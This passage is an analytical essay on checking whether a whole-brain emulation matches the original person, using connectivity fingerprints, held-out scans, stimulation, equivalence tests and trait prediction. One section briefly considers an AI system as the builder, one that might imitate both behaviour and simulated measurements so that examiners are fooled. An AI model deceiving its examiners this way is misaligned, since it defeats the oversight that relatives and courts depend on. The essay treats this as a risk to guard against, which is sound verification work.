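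Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether this shows that real nervous systems vary so much, and considered the matter unsettled. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, later reported that many important properties of the real circuit differ two- to sixfold between animals. The dispute matters less for emulation, because a computer can run a circuit that would never develop in a real lobster, so an incorrect emulation is possible even if real circuits vary little.

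A human connectivity profile has tens of thousands of numbers instead of 15, so it is harder to match by accident. But a profile of 268 regions still has only one number for every 2.4 million neurons. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, this kind of disparity inevitably means that many circuits can produce the same activity, with "cryptic" differences that do not show in the output.

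Some differences would stay hidden however long the recording lasted. In the random-number example, A drives B. If B drives A instead, with B = e₁ and A = 0.6 · e₁ + 0.8 · e₂, the correlation is again 0.6, so the profile is the same.

An emulation's builder would have a map of the actual wiring, whereas Prinz and colleagues did not use one to set the strengths of their synapses. How much the map helps seems to depend on the circuit. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, models based on the measured wiring of the fruit fly's visual system predict neural responses in dozens of experimental conditions with only a handful of adjustable settings. But simulated networks with the same wiring that performed the same task could still have different internal activity, according to a seminar abstract on World Wide (2024). Recordings from a small subset of neurons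 removed that ambiguity, but regional averages from fMRI may not resolve it as well.

The number of wrong circuits that pass also depends on how strict the test is. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, looked for the smallest sets of neurons that could keep a simulated fly walking. They found one minimal circuit, with 148 neurons, when they allowed an average loss of 0.05 on their performance score, but other circuits of 148 and 149 neurons passed too when they allowed 0.10. These results apply only to the simulator and to the circuits the search reached.

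### When a match earns a reward

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect companies to compete over emulations and sell them in tiers of quality. They also want legal standards with a minimum set of standardised tests. A company that has to pass a known test has a reason to work on its score, and it can do so without committing fraud. Its engineers could keep every change that raises the score, drop every change that lowers it, and defend each decision separately.

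Someone could also change the data instead of the emulation. *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* (2023) reports that very small alterations to connectivity data drastically changed the performance of models that relied on the data. An examiner looking over the altered data would probably not notice the changes.

The builder might be an AI system. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, considers how to instruct a powerful AI to scan a human brain and run an adequate simulation of it. He worries more about errors than deceit. If every simulated synapse released slightly more serotonin, the change at each one might fall within its normal variation. But the changes would all be in the same direction, so together they could turn the person into a psychopath. Tests of single neurons could miss this. A whole-brain comparison seems better suited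 to catching a shift that affects every region, provided the shift is larger than the person's normal day-to-day variation.

In a comment on the same page, Paul Christiano suggests a contest between the builder and an equally competent examiner, who tries to tell the model from the original by its behaviour. He adds that the examiner could request simulated measurements of the emulated brain, similar to the check considered here, but doubts that this would help much. He doesn't say why, but one possible reason is that a builder able to imitate the behaviour could imitate the measurements too.

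His doubt is more convincing if the examiner is as capable as the builder and can ask for anything. Relatives who have only a few weeks of conversation to go on are in a much weaker position, so extra evidence could help them more. But the examiners should read out the simulated neural activity and run the forward model themselves, because a finished scan supplied by the builder could have been produced by any method, including the random-number method.

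### Testing on scans the builder never had

The obvious guard against tuning is to test the emulation on held-out scans, because copying the noise in one scan does not help it match another. But each held-out scan is a proper test only once. If the builder learns the score, adjusts the emulation and tries again, the scan has become part of the fitting data. The examiners should therefore release no scores until the builder has submitted a final version, and keep some sessions unused in case a second test is needed.

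Testing against held-out sessions of the same kind still leaves a large gap, because the person's profile is stable. Suppose the builder has five resting sessions and the examiners have five others. For an edge with an intraclass correlation of 0.36, an average over five sessions has a reliability of 0.74 by the Spearman–Brown formula. After subtracting the group average, the person's two sets of sessions should correlate at about 0.74. A random-number generator set to reproduce the builder's average would match the examiners' average just as well. The test would show that the emulation has the person's profile, but not that it produces the profile as the person's brain did.

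Holding back an entire condition is harder to get around. For example, the builder might receive the resting scans while the examiners keep the task and film scans. A random-number generator cannot respond to a film. When the examiners check whether the emulation's profile shifts from rest to a task as the person's did, they should first subtract the comparison group's average shift, because a builder who guessed the task could add the typical response from other people's scans.

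Vargas and Prinz (2007), in *Does reliable neuromodulation require that neuronal network parameters are tightly regulated?*, applied a test of this kind to the 452,516 lobster-like circuits. They simulated the effects of dopamine and, separately, of a drug that blocks one type of potassium channel, then compared each circuit's response with the real circuit's. Only some of the circuits responded correctly to either substance, and those that did still differed widely in some of their neurons and synapses. Testing under a new condition therefore rules out circuits that matched only under the old one, but it does not identify a single correct circuit.

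Passing a test on one task can be weak evidence about the neurons that another task needs. When Mahdavi and colleagues changed only the task in their fly simulation, the best circuits they found for the two tasks shared just 3 of the 11 neurons that the search could keep or remove. The held-out conditions for an emulation should therefore be as different from each other as possible, for example a film, a memory task and listening to speech.

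### Stimulating the brain and the emulation

Stimulation can distinguish circuits with identical connectivity profiles. If A drives B, as in B = 0.6 · A + 0.8 · e₂, stimulating A to raise it by 1 raises B by 0.6. If B drives A, the same stimulation leaves B unchanged. The correlation between A and B is 0.6 in both cases, so it can't show the direction of influence.

Researchers can briefly activate part of a living person's cortex with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends a magnetic pulse through the skull. They could record the response with EEG and later simulate the same pulse in the emulation. They would have to do the stimulation and EEG when they record the baseline, and calculate how the pulse spreads through that person's head. The method reaches mainly the outer parts of the brain, so it might miss errors deep inside.

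Work on crabs suggests that such tests can reveal real differences. In *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*, the pyloric rhythm broke down at different temperatures in different individuals, although the normal rhythm hardly differs between animals. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of control, since neurons that behave alike in isolation can respond very differently to the same disturbance.

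But Marder notes that all the crabs coped remarkably well with large disturbances, and that the differences in their circuits showed only under extreme ones, which made the rhythm collapse. Researchers can't subject a human volunteer to anything like that. They could apply a harsher disturbance to the emulation, but they would have no matching recording of the person, and they might harm the emulation. Safe stimulation would rule out some wrong circuits but miss those that go wrong only under severe stress.

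### Who keeps the baseline

All of these tests depend on the builder not having the answers. For now, any arrangement for keeping them secret is inferred from the risks above. The independent custodian who holds the baseline could also choose the test conditions and reveal them only after the builder has submitted the emulation. On the day of each scan, the custodian could publish a cryptographic hash of the recording, which is a short code calculated from the file that would be different after almost any change to it. The hash would show that nobody had altered the file since then, but not that the recording was correct.

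Custody of the baseline is not enough if the person also had hospital scans or took part in research, because a builder could fit the emulation to those recordings instead. The builder should list every recording of the person that went into the emulation, and the examiners should look for any missing from the list. Even strict custody does not prevent an honest builder from arriving at the wrong circuit.

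The examiners also need to know how often their procedure passes a wrong emulation. They can't learn this from a human brain, because nobody knows its correct circuit. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, states in its newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), that no validated working model of any brain exists, even for animals with a few hundred neurons. Its Brain Emulation Challenge therefore generates synthetic brains whose true structure is known, so that researchers can see where their reconstructions fail. Examiners could similarly build deliberately wrong reconstructions of a synthetic brain, calculate their scans and count how many pass.

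### Linssen and Koene's proposal

Linssen and Koene, of the Carboncopies Foundation, propose testing an emulation at two levels. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match those of the original person. Their proposal is conceptual, and they assume that emulation will work.

The tests of network dynamics cover how much individual neurons and groups of neurons fire, the intervals between spikes, the correlations between neurons, repeated firing patterns, synchrony and the response to outside stimuli. Linssen and Koene want many measures because there is no simple way to compare two systems this complex. In one of their examples, the computer updates the simulation at intervals that are too long, which makes neurons fire together when they shouldn't. A measure of synchrony could detect this error even if a conversation with the emulation never did.

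The tests of skill and behaviour draw on standard psychology and cover memory, planning, attention, language, movement and social understanding, as well as the person's own memories and professional expertise. Linssen and Koene stress that the results should match the original person's and are not scores to improve. An emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. The same rule is useful for comparing scans, where a builder might be tempted to treat a higher correlation as a better product.

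Most of Linssen and Koene's network tests require spikes from individual neurons. Comparing connectivity profiles is a much coarser version of their correlation tests, but researchers can measure a profile across the original person's whole brain. The comparison can't replace the tests of skill, since profiles are only weakly linked to people's traits. Linssen and Koene expect tests that measure the same thing to agree, even when one examines the network and the other examines skill. If an emulation matched the scans but had lost the person's memories, the examiners should conclude that the scan comparison was insensitive to that loss.

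Linssen and Koene also suggest running variants of an emulation with different time steps or numerical precision, as a reference for judging the tests. Examiners could use such variants to check the scan comparison. If they degraded the emulation until it failed memory tests and its connectivity profile still matched the original person's, a match would be weak evidence that the person had been preserved.

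Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient", and note that it is unclear which scores would be adequate. Their standardised battery also conflicts somewhat with the need for held-out data, because builders can prepare for a public test. Regulators could publish the types of test and the scoring rules, while the custodian kept the particular films, tasks and recordings secret.

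They recommend running the first battery right after the upload, under defined conditions, because the experience of being uploaded could itself change someone's personality, desires and goals. The same reasoning applies to the scans. If examiners waited a year, they could not easily tell an error in the emulation from something the emulation had learned since.

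## Deciding how much mismatch counts as a change

Suppose the custodian has kept the baseline secret, the builder has submitted a final version, and the examiners have run the forward model themselves. They now have a score for how similar the emulation's connectivity profile is to the person's. The score will be below 1, because even the person's own scans do not match each other perfectly. The examiners have to decide how low it can fall before they conclude that the emulation differs from the person.

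How much mismatch counts as a change depends on what the people checking the emulation want to find out. Engineers of fingerprint and face scanners distinguish two tasks, as Fraschini, Demuru and colleagues explain in *Connectome brain fingerprinting* (2025). Identification, the task in most of the studies described so far, compares one sample with everyone on file. Verification compares it only with the records of the person it supposedly comes from. Checking an emulation adds a third task, change detection, which tests whether a profile lies outside the person's own normal variation.

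| Task | Question | What the examiners need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Whose profile is this? | How similar the profile is to everybody's baseline |
| Verification | Does this profile belong to P? | How similar P's sessions are to each other, and how similar strangers are to P |
| Change detection | Is this profile normal for P? | How much P's sessions vary |

### The two ways of being wrong

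A verification system accepts a sample if its similarity exceeds a threshold. The false accept rate is the share of samples from other people that the system accepts. The false reject rate is the share of samples from the right person that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false accept rate and raises the false reject rate. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. An equal error rate of 0 means that some threshold completely separates the right person's samples from other people's.

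The equal error rate is useful for comparing methods but is a poor guide to setting the threshold for an emulation, because the two errors cause different harms. A false rejection might lead the builder to damage a faithful emulation by trying to repair it, while a false acceptance might lead relatives and courts to treat an altered person as the original.

### Scores based on averages

Many fingerprinting studies report differential identifiability, or I(diff), instead of error rates. *The quest for identifiability in human functional connectomes* (Amico and Goñi, 2018) introduced this score, which is the average similarity between scans of the same person minus the average similarity between scans of different people, multiplied by 100.

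They used I(diff) to tune a method of cleaning profiles. They took two scans each from 100 unrelated adults, with profiles covering 374 regions, and applied principal component analysis, which finds patterns of edges that vary together across scans and ranks them by how much variation they explain. They then rebuilt every profile from only the highest-ranked patterns, assuming the lowest-ranked ones were mostly noise, and chose the number of patterns that gave the highest I(diff). For resting scans the best number was 80. Identification accuracy between two days rose from 94 to 98 per cent in one direction and from 93 to 97 per cent in the other. Profiles rebuilt from 200 scanner images even had a higher I(diff) than the original profiles from 1,200.

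This cleaning could hide the faults that examiners are looking for. With 374 regions, a profile has 69,751 edges, and the method would rebuild the emulation's profile from 80 patterns found in healthy volunteers. If a fault changed the edges at random, those patterns could reproduce only about 80/69,751, or 0.1 per cent, of the variance it added, and the rest would be removed along with the noise. A fault that resembled an ordinary difference between people would survive better. Nobody has tried this with an emulation, but the arithmetic is a good reason to keep the uncleaned profiles for change detection.

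I(diff) describes a whole group. For single people, da Silva Castanheira, Orozco Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Brief segments of neurophysiological activity enable individual differentiation*, defined a score called D-self and applied it to MEG recordings:

D-self = (similarity to oneself − average similarity to others) / standard deviation of the similarities to others.

A person whose profile resembles many other people's has a low D-self, even if it hardly changes from one day to the next.

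Fraschini and colleagues tested how well either score reflects the error rate. They simulated 256 scenarios with different averages and spreads of similarity, keeping the average higher for the same person than for different people, and calculated I(diff), D-self and the equal error rate in each. The equal error rate correlated at −0.71 with I(diff) and at −0.54 with D-self, so higher scores tended to accompany fewer errors. But among the scenarios with an equal error rate of 0, both scores ranged from very low to very high.

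Suppose that scans of the same person correlate at 0.80 on average and scans of strangers at 0.60. I(diff) is then 20, however much the individual scores vary, but the error rate depends on that variation. If both sets of scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, a threshold of 0.70 is five standard deviations from either average and there are almost no errors. If the standard deviation is 0.20, the same threshold is half a standard deviation from either average and misclassifies 31 per cent of same-person pairs and 31 per cent of stranger pairs.

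The simulations do not show how often real data are this misleading, and Fraschini and colleagues thought analyzing real data was unnecessary because their point was general. The simulations are enough to establish that an examiner cannot determine an error rate from either score alone.

### A worked example

Suppose person P's baseline has ten sessions (all figures here are invented). The examiners correlate each session's profile with the average of the other nine, because a session would look too similar to an average that included it. The ten correlations have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation (SD) of 0.03. Strangers' profiles correlate with P's average profile at a mean of 0.45, with an SD of 0.05. The emulation's profile, from a simulated scan as long and as noisy as the real ones, correlates with P's average profile at 0.72.

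| Compared with | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | (0.72 − 0.45) / 0.05 | 5.4 SD above their average |
| P's own sessions | (0.72 − 0.80) / 0.03 | 2.7 SD below P's average |

The emulation's D-self is 5.4. If the scores follow a normal curve, only about one stranger in 30 million would be this similar to P, so the emulation passes identification easily. It also passes verification at the equal-error threshold of 0.67, where about six in a million strangers would be accepted and about six in a million of P's own sessions would be rejected.

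Change detection, by contrast, would flag the emulation if the examiners set the limit at two SD below P's own average. That limit is 0.74, and the emulation scored 0.72. P would ordinarily score that low in only about one in 260 sessions.

That last figure is too low, because ten sessions give only a rough estimate of P's average and spread. The t-distribution, which has wider tails than the normal curve, allows for this and gives about one in 60. The examiners would still flag the emulation, but they should also record it again, because a low score caused by one unlucky recording would probably not recur. If the score stayed low, the difference would be a lasting one, though it could still come from the forward model rather than the simulated neurons.

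### How a small fault disappears

The correlation between two profiles is the average, over all edges, of the product of the two values, once each is expressed in SDs from its own profile's mean. Suppose unrelated values with the same mean and spread replace a fraction f of the emulation's edges. The products for those edges average zero, so the similarity falls from r to

(1 − f) · r.

Replacing 1 per cent of the edges in an otherwise perfect emulation of P (358 edges in a 268-region parcellation) therefore lowers its expected score from 0.80 to 0.792. The fall is about a quarter of the SD of the scores from P's own sessions, so nobody would notice it.

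The fault would have to affect 7.5 per cent of the edges, or about 2,700, to lower the average score to the limit of 0.74. Ten regions have 2,625 edges in total, including those that link them to the rest of the brain. An emulation with all of these edges wrong would still score just above the limit on average, even though the ten regions contain more than three billion neurons.

Some faults that affect the whole brain don't lower the score. Adding 0.1 to every edge, or halving every edge, leaves the correlation between the profiles unchanged, because the calculation removes each profile's mean and spread. The examiners should therefore also compare the average strength and spread of the edges.

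Scans of patients suggest that the problem arises in practice. Ielo, Genovese and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Brain connectivity fingerprinting as a predictive biomarker of art therapy outcomes*, split one scan per participant in half and matched the halves. Accuracy was 100 per cent for 23 people with Parkinson's disease and for a control group. The similarity between a person's two halves did not differ between the groups, and differential identifiability was almost identical, at 0.618 and 0.617 (not multiplied by 100). Yet 104 edges, about 0.13 per cent of the total, were significantly less reliable in the patients. This was a difference between groups within a single session, so it does not show that anyone could detect such a change in one person.

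### Testing each network separately

A concentrated fault is much easier to find by testing a smaller set of edges. In the 268-region parcellation, the medial frontal network has 29 regions and 406 edges among them. If all 358 wrong edges were in that network, its similarity would fall from 0.80 to about 0.09, while the whole-brain score would still be 0.792. If they were scattered evenly, each network's similarity would fall by 1 per cent, and testing the networks separately would not help.

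Smaller sets of edges also give noisier scores. In *Inferring the heritability of large-scale functional networks*, Ribeiro, dos Santos and colleagues (2021) identified 97.8 per cent of 380 people using the whole brain, 93.9 per cent using the medial frontal network and 91.8 per cent using the frontoparietal network. Accuracy was lower for the other networks. Each network therefore needs its own limit, based on how much P's sessions vary in that network.

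Each added test raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test wrongly flags a faithful emulation 5 per cent of the time and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^k for k tests.

| What the examiners test | Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1 | 5% |
| Each of eight networks | 8 | 34% |
| Each network and each pair of networks | 36 | 84% |
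| Every edge | 35,778 | Practically certain, with about 1,800 false alarms expected |

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. With 36 tests, the limit for each would move from 1.6 SD below P's average to 3.0 SD below it, so more real faults would go undetected. For single edges, researchers usually control the false discovery rate instead, as Ielo and colleagues did. This rate is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged edges.

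The table somewhat overstates the risk of a false alarm, because the tests are not independent. If P was drowsy in one session, several networks would probably score low together. The examiners could measure the actual false-alarm rate on the comparison group, if those volunteers also had repeated scans. They would treat one session from each volunteer as if it came from an emulation, run all the tests on it, and count how many volunteers they wrongly flagged.

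### Altered copies as the comparison group

In most fingerprinting studies, the false accept rate measures how often a test mistakes a stranger for the original person, not how often it would accept a flawed copy of P. The flawed copy is the greater concern for emulation, because a builder is unlikely to deliver a stranger's brain by mistake.

In biometrics, a system's performance against strangers is a poor guide to its performance on harder cases. *Handwritten Signature Verification Using Hand-Worn Devices* (2016) separates random forgeries, in which the forger writes their own signature without having seen the victim's, from skilled forgeries, in which the forger has the victim's signature and often practises it. The study reports separate results for skilled forgeries because they are harder to detect.

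Face recognition is a more dramatic case. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) report US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests of whether programs can tell twins apart in photographs. They set each program's threshold so that it wrongly accepted one in 10,000 pairs of same-sex strangers as the same person. At that threshold, five of the best programs accepted 99.5 to 99.6 per cent of identical-twin pairs as one person. A threshold high enough to exclude twins would have made the programs reject too many genuine matches to be usable.

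Connectivity profiles distinguish twins better than faces do. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed each person's own second scan from the set, the closest remaining match was the person's twin 57.2 per cent of the time for identical twins and 8.9 per cent for fraternal twins. With the second scan back in the set, they could still identify almost everyone, twins included. *Genetic foundations of interindividual neurophysiological variability* (da Silva Castanheira, Poli and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from MEG in 89 people. Identical twins matched each other 61.5 per cent of the time and fraternal twins 5.2 per cent, but the researchers could still tell identical twins apart.

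This is encouraging, but an altered copy would be much harder to tell apart from P than a twin would be. It would have P's own wiring, including the effects of P's experiences, except where the fault lay. The worked example uses an average of 0.60 for the twin, which is also invented, and gives the copies the same SD as P's own sessions. With the limit of 0.74, the examiners would accept the following shares.

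| Profile | Average similarity | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0.45 | Fewer than one in 100 million |
| Identical twin | 0.60 | 0.3% |
| Copy with 20% of edges replaced | 0.64 | 0.04% |
| Copy with 10% replaced | 0.72 | 25% |
| Copy with 5% replaced | 0.76 | 75% |
| Copy with 1% replaced | 0.792 | 96% |
| Faithful copy | 0.80 | 98% |

A test that almost never accepts a stranger would accept a copy with 1 per cent of its edges replaced nearly as often as a faithful one.

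More recordings of the emulation would help only up to a point. The examiners could run it through hundreds of simulated scans, but P's average comes from ten sessions and has a standard error of 0.03/√10, or about 0.0095. That is already larger than the 0.008 difference they would be trying to detect.

No existing data set shows how similar an altered copy would be to its original, so the examiners would have to make altered copies themselves. They could damage copies of the emulation in known ways, for example by weakening one type of synapse by 5 per cent, then record each copy and report the false accept rate for every kind and size of damage. A serious objection to doing this with a human emulation is that it may be wrong to run damaged copies of what may be a person. Using the synthetic brains that the Carboncopies Foundation generates would avoid this objection, but the false accept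 rates might not apply to a human brain.

### Showing that two profiles are close enough

An emulation can score within P's normal range even if something has changed, because a weak test can miss the difference. With fewer sessions and shorter scans, P's average and normal range become less certain, and it gets harder to show that any emulation is different. If a non-significant difference counted as proof of sameness, builders would have an incentive to ask for as little testing as possible.

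An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference between the emulation and the original person is too large to tolerate, and the emulation passes only if the data rule that out. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, and researchers look for evidence against it. Drug regulators use equivalence tests for generic medicines.

The examiners first choose a margin Δ, the largest difference they would accept. They record the person and the emulation in several sessions each and compare every session with a reference profile built from other sessions of the person, so that no recording counts twice. If d is the emulation's average similarity minus the person's and SE is the standard error of that difference, the emulation passes if

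(d + Δ) / SE and (Δ − d) / SE

both exceed the critical value of the t-distribution for a one-sided 5 per cent test. This is the same as requiring the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for d to lie between −Δ and Δ.

The upper bound on similarity matters as well as the lower one. If an emulation resembled the reference more than the person's own sessions did, it would probably have too little simulated scanner noise, or its builder might have fitted it to the reference.

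In this example, the margin is 0.04, which corresponds to replacing 5 per cent of the edges. The person's sessions have an average similarity of 0.80 to the reference, and both sets of sessions have an SD of 0.03.

| Sessions each | Emulation's average | 90% interval for the difference | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 | −0.062 to 0.042 | No significant difference | Fails |
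| 10 | 0.79 | −0.033 to 0.013 | No significant difference | Passes |
| 25 | 0.78 | −0.034 to −0.006 | Significant difference | Passes |
| 10 | 0.72 | −0.103 to −0.057 | Significant difference | Fails |

With three sessions each, the ordinary test finds no difference, but the data are also compatible with a fall of 0.06, which is more than the examiners would tolerate. With 25 sessions, there is a measurable difference between the emulation and the person, but it is smaller than the examiners' margin.

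If the examiners use equivalence tests and require the emulation to pass in every network, they do not need to correct for the number of tests, because an emulation with an unacceptable fault in any one network has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing there. However, testing more networks makes a faithful emulation more likely to fail. If it had a 90 per cent chance of passing in each of eight networks, and the results were independent, it would pass all eight only 43 per cent of the time. Recording more sessions would improve its chances, but the person has to complete theirs before the emulation exists.

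Statistical methods cannot determine the margin. A value of 0.04 is convenient for an example, but nobody knows whether an emulation with 5 per cent of its edges replaced would have lost anything the person cared about. The damaged copies could help with the choice. If they began to fail memory or personality tests once their similarity had fallen by 0.02, a margin of 0.04 would be too large.

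## What connectivity profiles reveal about traits and values

Examiners could choose a tolerable mismatch with more confidence if they knew which edges were related to a person's abilities, character or values. Relatives would care more about a lost sense of fairness than about slightly odd connections between visual areas. For about a decade, researchers have tried to predict these qualities from connectivity profiles. They do better than chance for some traits, though usually not by much.

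### From a profile to a predicted score

The usual method for predicting traits from connectivity profiles is connectome-based predictive modelling, which needs a group of people who have each had a brain scan and taken a test. Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024) report in *Choosing explanation over performance* that about a third of the studies in one review of intelligence prediction relied on it. Mantwill, Gell and colleagues (2022) also used this method in *Brain connectivity fingerprinting and behavioural prediction rest on distinct functional systems*.

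1. Divide the people into ten groups and set one aside.
2. In the other nine groups, correlate each edge with the test score across people, and keep the edges whose correlation passes a threshold, such as p < 0.01.
3. For each person, add up the kept edges that rise with the score. This gives one number per person, S. (The edges that fall as the score rises go into a separate sum.)
4. Fit a straight line, score = a + b · S, through the nine groups.
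5. Add up the same edges for each person in the group set aside, and read their predicted score off the line.
6. Repeat until every group has had its turn, then correlate the predicted scores with the real ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line for a 24-item reasoning test is score = 5 + 10 · S, where S is the sum of a person's kept edges. A left-out person with S = 1.2 gets a predicted score of 17. Their actual score, which was not used to fit the model, is 15.

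Testing on people left out is essential because there are so many edges. If none of the 35,778 edges in a 268-region parcellation were related to the test score, about 358 would still pass a threshold of p < 0.01 by chance. A line fitted to their sum would match the scores in the nine groups used to select them, then fail to predict the scores in the tenth. Mantwill and colleagues also repeated the division into groups 100 times, averaged each person's predictions, and compared the result with 1,000 reruns on shuffled scores.

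Thiele and colleagues object that the threshold discards edges that are individually weak but useful together, and that fitting a straight line misses nonlinear relationships. Other methods give every edge a weight.

### Intelligence

*Functional connectome fingerprinting* (Finn, Shen and colleagues, 2015) reported the first well-known result. Connectivity profiles identified people and also predicted their fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. In 118 people, the predicted and real scores correlated at 0.50. The networks that best predicted intelligence were also the best at telling people apart, so it seemed that the features that distinguish people were also related to their cognitive ability.

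The correlation was smaller in larger samples. Members of the same group later found 0.22 in 606 people. Dubois and colleagues (2018) used 884 people and kept families together when splitting them into training and test sets, so that no model was tested on the twin of someone it had trained on. With methods as close as possible to the original, they got about 0.09. Better alignment of the brains and a model that used many edges at once raised this to 0.26.

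A study by Thiele and colleagues illustrates how accurate recent predictions are. The researchers combined 12 cognitive measures into three scores and trained nonlinear models to predict them from scans taken at rest and during seven tasks. In 610 people, the correlation between predicted and measured scores, averaged over these conditions, was 0.31 for general intelligence, 0.27 for crystallised intelligence (the use of acquired knowledge) and 0.20 for fluid intelligence. Scans from a language or memory task predicted general intelligence better than those from an emotion or movement task.

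More detailed measurements help somewhat. *Performing group-level functional image analyses based on homologous functional regions* reports a correlation of 0.30 for fluid intelligence when regions are drawn separately for each person. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* reports that, in 876 people, connectivity patterns inside regions predicted intelligence better than region-by-region profiles did. The region-by-region profile used for fingerprinting therefore averages away some of the information a scan contains about intelligence.

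Predictions also improve with a better test of intelligence. Many of these figures come from a short reasoning test that takes less than ten minutes and probably correlates with general intelligence at only 0.5 to 0.7. Using a combined score from ten tests and an hour of resting scans per person, researchers have predicted 20 per cent of the variance in intelligence scores, a correlation of about 0.45.

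Even a correlation of 0.45 between predicted and actual scores leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so someone who guessed 100 for everybody would typically be wrong by about 15 points. A model with a correlation of 0.31 would typically be wrong by 14.3 points, and one with a correlation of 0.45 by 13.4. An examiner who wants to know whether an emulation has kept the original's reasoning ability should give it a reasoning test.

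Thiele and colleagues also found that leaving out any one network did not significantly change how well intelligence could be predicted. For most scanning conditions, a single network was enough if it was involved in attention, control or self-directed thought. The information about intelligence is spread out and partly repeated across the brain. A model can predict intelligence without the frontoparietal network because other networks differ between people in related ways, but a person may still need that network to think.

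### Personality and politics

A connectivity check on an emulation would be more useful for character and values, which are harder to test directly than reasoning ability, but connectivity predicts them less well. Dubois and colleagues tried to predict the Big Five personality traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from an hour of resting scans per person in the same 884 people. They could reliably predict only openness, at a correlation of 0.24. The brain patterns used to predict openness also differ a good deal between groups of participants, whereas those used to predict reasoning ability agree moderately well.

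Yang and colleagues (2022) recorded connectivity in 174 young adults under nine scanning conditions and trained neural networks to predict their ideology. They judged the predictions highly accurate and found that tasks involving memory retrieval, empathy and monetary reward were especially informative. They did not determine whether connectivity shapes political views or the reverse. The sample was small, with an average age of 21, and the model may rely on something that correlates with political views among students, such as family background.

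In surveys, more open people tend to hold more liberal views, so a profile might predict politics indirectly. Suppose openness correlates with ideology at 0.3, and the profile is related to ideology only through openness. Since the profile predicts openness at 0.24, it would predict ideology at about 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.07, or about half a per cent of the variance. There appear to be no large tests of whether connectivity predicts moral commitments, such as how someone weighs honesty against loyalty.

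| Predicted measure | Source | People | Correlation | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Finn and colleagues | 118 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Fluid intelligence | Mantwill and colleagues | 319 | 0.22 | 5% |
| Fluid intelligence | Thiele and colleagues | 610 | 0.20 | 4% |
| Crystallised intelligence | Thiele and colleagues | 610 | 0.27 | 7% |
| General intelligence | Thiele and colleagues | 610 | 0.31 | 10% |
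| Openness | Dubois and colleagues | 884 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Grip strength | Mantwill and colleagues | 319 | 0.44 | 19% |

The last column is the usual conversion into variance explained, and it is generous. A correlation ignores whether the predictions are the right size. If a model puts everyone in the right order but exaggerates the differences between them, the correlation stays high while the errors grow. A stricter measure is

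R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average score).

For openness, the stricter measure gives 2.4 per cent, while squaring the correlation gives 6. *Connectome-based predictive modeling of grip strength* (Ghaffari, Abouzaki and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for 52 older adults. The correlation of 0.42 squares to 18 per cent, but the stricter measure gives 10 per cent.

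Grip strength is the best-predicted measure in the table after Finn's early result. Men are on average much stronger than women, so a model that detects sex from connectivity could predict grip without detecting anything about strength. Ghaffari and colleagues removed the effects of age and sex before predicting. A model of values could make the same mistake by detecting a person's age or education instead of their values.

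### How many people a prediction needs

The drop from 0.50 to about 0.2 is part of a wider dispute. Marek and colleagues (2022) examined three data sets with about 50,000 people in total and found only tiny correlations between single brain measures and behavioural ones. The typical correlation was 0.01, and the strongest 1 per cent were above about 0.06. They concluded that studies of this kind need thousands of people to be reproducible, whereas the typical study had about 25.

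Studies that link single edges to traits need large samples. With 25 people, the correlation between two unrelated measures will fall between −0.40 and 0.40 in 95 per cent of samples. Detecting a true correlation of 0.06 four times out of five takes about 2,200 people for one edge, and about 9,000 with a Bonferroni correction for 35,778 edges. A small study that does find a correlation has almost certainly overestimated it.

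Spisak and colleagues (2023) agreed with Marek and colleagues about single edges but not about models that combine them. If 100 independent edges each correlate with a trait at 0.03, their best combination correlates with it at √(100 × 0.03²) = 0.30. Real edges carry overlapping information, so their combined correlation is lower than this, but it is still far higher than that of any single edge. Spisak and colleagues argued that the inflated results disappear when researchers test their models on people left out of the training data, and that many combined models then replicate in far smaller samples than Marek and colleagues had called for.

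Both sides can be right, because the sample size needed depends on the trait. Once a model exists, about 85 new people are enough to confirm a correlation of 0.30 between predicted and measured scores, the level for general intelligence. Confirming a correlation of 0.10, which would be respectable for most personality traits, takes about 780.

Finn and Rosenberg (2021), in *Beyond fingerprinting*, attribute the apparent decline in prediction accuracy with sample size mainly to publishing habits. Accuracy varies more between small samples, and journals publish the high results. Within one data set, Finn and Rosenberg expect accuracy to rise as the training group grows, until noise limits it.

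Ooi and colleagues (2025) found that for scans of up to 20 minutes, extra minutes per person improved trait prediction about as much as extra people. Beyond 20 minutes, adding people helped more. Gell and colleagues (2024) showed that unreliable behavioural tests also limit accuracy. In the standard formula, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(reliability of the scan measure × reliability of the test). If the true correlation were 0.40 and the reliabilities 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation would be 0.26.

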